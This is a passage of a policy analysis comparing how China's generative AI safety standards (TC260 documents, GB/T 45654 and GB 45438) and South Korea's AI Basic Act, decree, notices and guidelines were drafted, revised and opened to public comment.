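The national standard took longer. The draft is dated 17 May 2024 (ETO AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024), and comments were open until 22 July (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final text on 25 April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. It appeared on TC260's website on 30 June and took effect on 1 November, more than 17 months after the draft.

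SAMR and SAC's standard *Cybersecurity Technology…* (2025) lists 41 drafting organisations, up from 35 for the technical document. A count of the list gives 23 companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The others are universities, laboratories and state bodies, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list includes no consumer groups or foreign AI developers.

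Still, the Chinese standard gives more information about its authors than the European committee JTC 21 gives about its experts. It lists the main drafters and the organisations by name, but doesn't show which drafters belong to which organisation.

The two Chinese texts differ in several ways that matter to a provider:

| Subject | Technical document, 2024 | National standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
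| 90 per cent safe answers | Required in the assessment | Required in the main text |
| Refusal rates of 95 and 5 per cent | Required in the assessment | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Bank of 2,000 questions | Recommended in the main text | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Building on another company's model | The model must already be on file with the authorities | Rule left out |
| Supply of chips and software | The provider must assess its security | Rule left out |
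| Users who keep entering illegal content | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider sets and announces the limit |
| Models that run on a user's own device | No separate rules | Security module and update system required |

China's main standard for generative AI also lost its paragraph on deception, self-replication and weapons when it gained a higher formal status, so it now covers catastrophic risk less fully.

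Moving the refusal rates to a reference appendix may do little to relax the standard. The whole standard is voluntary, so the officials who handle filings decide how much the difference between a requirement and a reference matters. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration. If officials still expect a 95 per cent refusal rate, companies will still aim for it.

According to CSET's introduction to its translation of TC260's document, the rule on chips and software was added after the October 2023 draft. Outsiders therefore couldn't comment on it before it was final, and it was removed a year later. Neither text explains the change. One guess is that the drafters realised a company dependent on scarce foreign chips could do little about the continuity of its supply.

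The technical document cited the 2022 edition of TC260's glossary of security terms, but the national standard cites the glossary without specifying an edition. A new edition of the glossary could therefore change the meaning of a term in the safety standard without a revision of the standard.

People can't always read the final text. GB/T 45654 refers providers to a companion standard on training data, also issued in April 2025, for more detail. When CSET published its translation of the companion standard's draft, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, it had not found a full public copy of the final version.

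### Labelling: a standard that binds by law

The prefix "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, and "GB" marks a mandatory one. Among the four main standards for generative AI, only GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026). It took effect on 1 September 2025 and specifies what visible labels must look like and which data fields a file must carry to show that AI made it. Labelling was also first covered by a voluntary TC260 document, a 2023 practice guide mentioned in Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

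China's Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. Revising one takes more steps than revising a technical document:

1. The responsible government department proposes a revision, and the Standardization Administration decides whether to open a project. Companies and ordinary citizens can suggest one.
2. The department organises the drafting and publishes the draft for at least 60 days, or normally at least 30 in an emergency. A drafting note must accompany it and explain how the drafters handled major disagreements.
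3. Experts review the revised text, and the Standardization Administration checks it and notifies trading partners where necessary.
4. The State Council, China's cabinet, or a body it has authorised approves the standard.

The government must also make the text of each mandatory standard available for free and review the standard at least every five years.

Changing a data field in an image file therefore requires a longer procedure than the one TC260 used for the pass mark that decides whether a chatbot can launch. The procedure depends on a document's formal status, but the technical document containing the pass mark got its power from the filing system.

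### South Korea: four layers of rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act requires operators of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties apply to systems whose training computation exceeds a threshold that the Act leaves to a presidential decree.

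| Document | Who can change it | What it settles on safety | Usual public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | National Assembly | The duties, and the use of computation to decide who has them | Bills are published |
| Enforcement Decree | The President, after cabinet approval | The threshold of 10^26 operations | 40 days |
| Safety notice | The ministry | Further criteria, methods and reporting deadlines | 20 days |
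| Guidelines | The ministry | Explanations and examples | Usually none |

South Korea's computation threshold, reported in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. Systems above it are not automatically subject to the safety duties. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* reports that the draft notice added risk-based criteria. The broadcaster SBS reported that officials said at a January briefing they would weigh computation together with a system's design goals and risk.

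Korean officials said at the time that no model in Korea or abroad met the test, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Yet California's law uses the same numerical threshold, and Anthropic already had a framework for complying with it. Korea's extra criteria probably explain most of the difference, although the ministry may also have had too little information about how developers trained their models.

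The ministry can therefore alter who is covered without changing the threshold. If it decided in 2027 that the safety duties should apply to the models that are best at hacking, and those models were already above 10^26 operations, it could loosen the risk criteria in its notice without a cabinet vote, after announcing the change publicly for about 20 days. A notice authorized by an Act binds companies much as a decree does.

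The penalties are light. A company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300), and only if it ignores an order to correct a breach. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year. Its release on the draft decree, MSIT (2025), described this as a grace period for fines. By January, officials said they would generally not investigate companies during that period either, and might extend it. Although the Act's safety duties have been law since January, the ministry decides when a breach has consequences.

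### Forty days of comments and a reply in two

The ministry first presented its plans for the decree, notices and guidelines on 17 September 2025 and collected opinions informally, according to Asia Business Daily. In this round, CCIA, an American technology trade association, asked for more precise definitions and raised concerns about the transparency duties and how the ministry would decide which systems were *high-impact* (CCIA, 2025). High-impact systems are those used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

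Korea's Administrative Procedures Act normally requires the government to publish a draft decree for at least 40 days. The ministry published the draft enforcement decree of the AI Basic Act from 12 November to 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. On the last day, the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to suspend Articles 31 to 36, which contain the Act's main duties for companies (BSA, 2025).

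Other critics thought the draft was too weak. The National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body, recommended improvements on 21 December. In *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations*, Korean civil society organisations backed the commission and accused the ministry of favouring industry over the people AI might harm.

The ministry replied publicly on 24 December, two days after comments closed. According to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025), it identified five disputed subjects:

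- who counts as an AI business and which duties apply to each type;
- transparency;
- safety duties;
- how to confirm that a system is high-impact;
- the duties of companies that operate high-impact systems.

The South Korean government announced that it would finalise the decree with "minor amendments" and reflect as many of the other points as possible in later notices and guidelines. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, adds that the government rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly.

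Two days gave the ministry very little time to reconsider the decree, though it could have read many of the comments as they arrived and had already heard from the main industry groups in the autumn. The National Human Rights Commission's opinion was only three days old, and the law was due to take effect within a month, so anyone who asked for a major change in the last week had little chance of getting it.

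Leaving points to the guidelines also meant that commenters could win only non-binding changes on those points. A clearer definition in the decree would have been binding, and the government would normally have to publish a draft for 40 days before removing it. The ministry can change the same definition in a guideline at any time. Guidelines suit a company that wants quick clarification of a borderline case, but they are worse for someone who wants protection from a high-impact system, because a court can't enforce a guideline against the company operating the system.

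### What South Korea changed in 2026

The National Assembly amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. To carry out that amendment, the ministry published a draft revised decree on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The cabinet approved the decree on 14 July (MLex, *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect a week later.

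The revision covered public procurement, support for start-ups and help for people who find AI hard to use or afford. It didn't change the safety duties, but it shows how fast the procedure can be. The new decree took effect 61 days after the proposal, and the comment period was 30 days instead of the usual 40. A change to the 10^26 threshold could presumably go through as quickly, in well under half the median time for recent American rules.

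The ministry may want to drop the computation threshold. On 25 March it convened a review panel with separate groups for academics and lawyers, industry, and civil society. ZDNet Korea reported that the ministry's examples of possible amendments, none of them settled, included basing the safety duties on actual risk instead of computation. The ministry had acknowledged that no Korean company's model reached the threshold, which would take tens of thousands of graphics processors running for months.

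The ministry can't replace the computing threshold with a measure of risk by itself, because the Act refers to computation. The cabinet can change the number from 10^26, but changing what is measured requires a vote in the National Assembly. It makes sense for the Assembly to decide this. A computing threshold is crude, but a developer can check it before training starts, while a test of "actual risk" would give the ministry much more discretion over which companies to regulate.

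The panel was meant to produce drafts in June and lead to reforms in the fourth quarter. Members of the Assembly didn't wait for it and introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One bill would let the state designate models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The amendment that passed in October, on a different subject, requires organisations that build training data with government money to share that data through a public hub, the news agency Newspim reported.

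On 6 November, South Korea's presidential committee on AI strategy adopted a policy for future legislation. OhmyNews reports that under the policy, ministries should usually amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a new one, but should act immediately when there is a confirmed danger to life or basic rights that no rule covers. The committee had good reason to want more orderly lawmaking, because members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI since the current National Assembly's term began in 2024.

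The ministry is also rewriting two guidelines, one on how to tell whether a system is high-impact and one on what the operator of such a system must do. Officials told Seoul Shinmun in September that they were collecting cases of harm to use in the new text. They planned to finish by January 2027 and publish in the first half of that year at the latest. Companies decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact and can ask the ministry if they are unsure, but only about ten had asked.

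Industry is also trying to influence the new text. On 22 October the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests, including clearer rules for the most powerful models and more predictability about any expansion of regulation, according to Cho's *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*. The federation wants the guidelines to list some uses that are not high-impact, such as using cell tests to predict whether a drug is toxic. The ministry can add this list itself, and a patients' group that disagreed might not see it until the ministry published it.

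### Can an outsider see why the text changed?

In China, TC260 published its drafts, so anyone who reads Chinese or uses CSET's translations can compare them with the final texts line by line and see what changed. The reasons for the changes are much harder to find. A researcher can see that the paragraph on self-replication and weapons was removed, but can't tell whether a company objected to it, a ministry wanted to cover it elsewhere, or the drafters thought it too vague for a standard. The drafting note for a mandatory standard helps more, but the department publishes it with the draft, before the public has commented.

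South Korea's ministry answered objections publicly, which makes some decisions easier to follow. For example, BSA published its request to suspend the main duties, and the ministry's refusal was also public. But the ministry grouped its answers by subject, so someone who objected to one of the risk criteria for powerful models would learn only that safety duties were among the disputed issues. Points that the ministry moved to guidelines are even harder to trace, because an outsider has to search each new edition of the guidelines for them.

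Korean law requires the government to tell people who comment on a draft decree what it did with their comments. Unlike an American agency, it can reply privately, so journalists and rival companies may not see the answer. The ministry has to prepare these replies anyway, so publishing them with the final decree would take little extra work.
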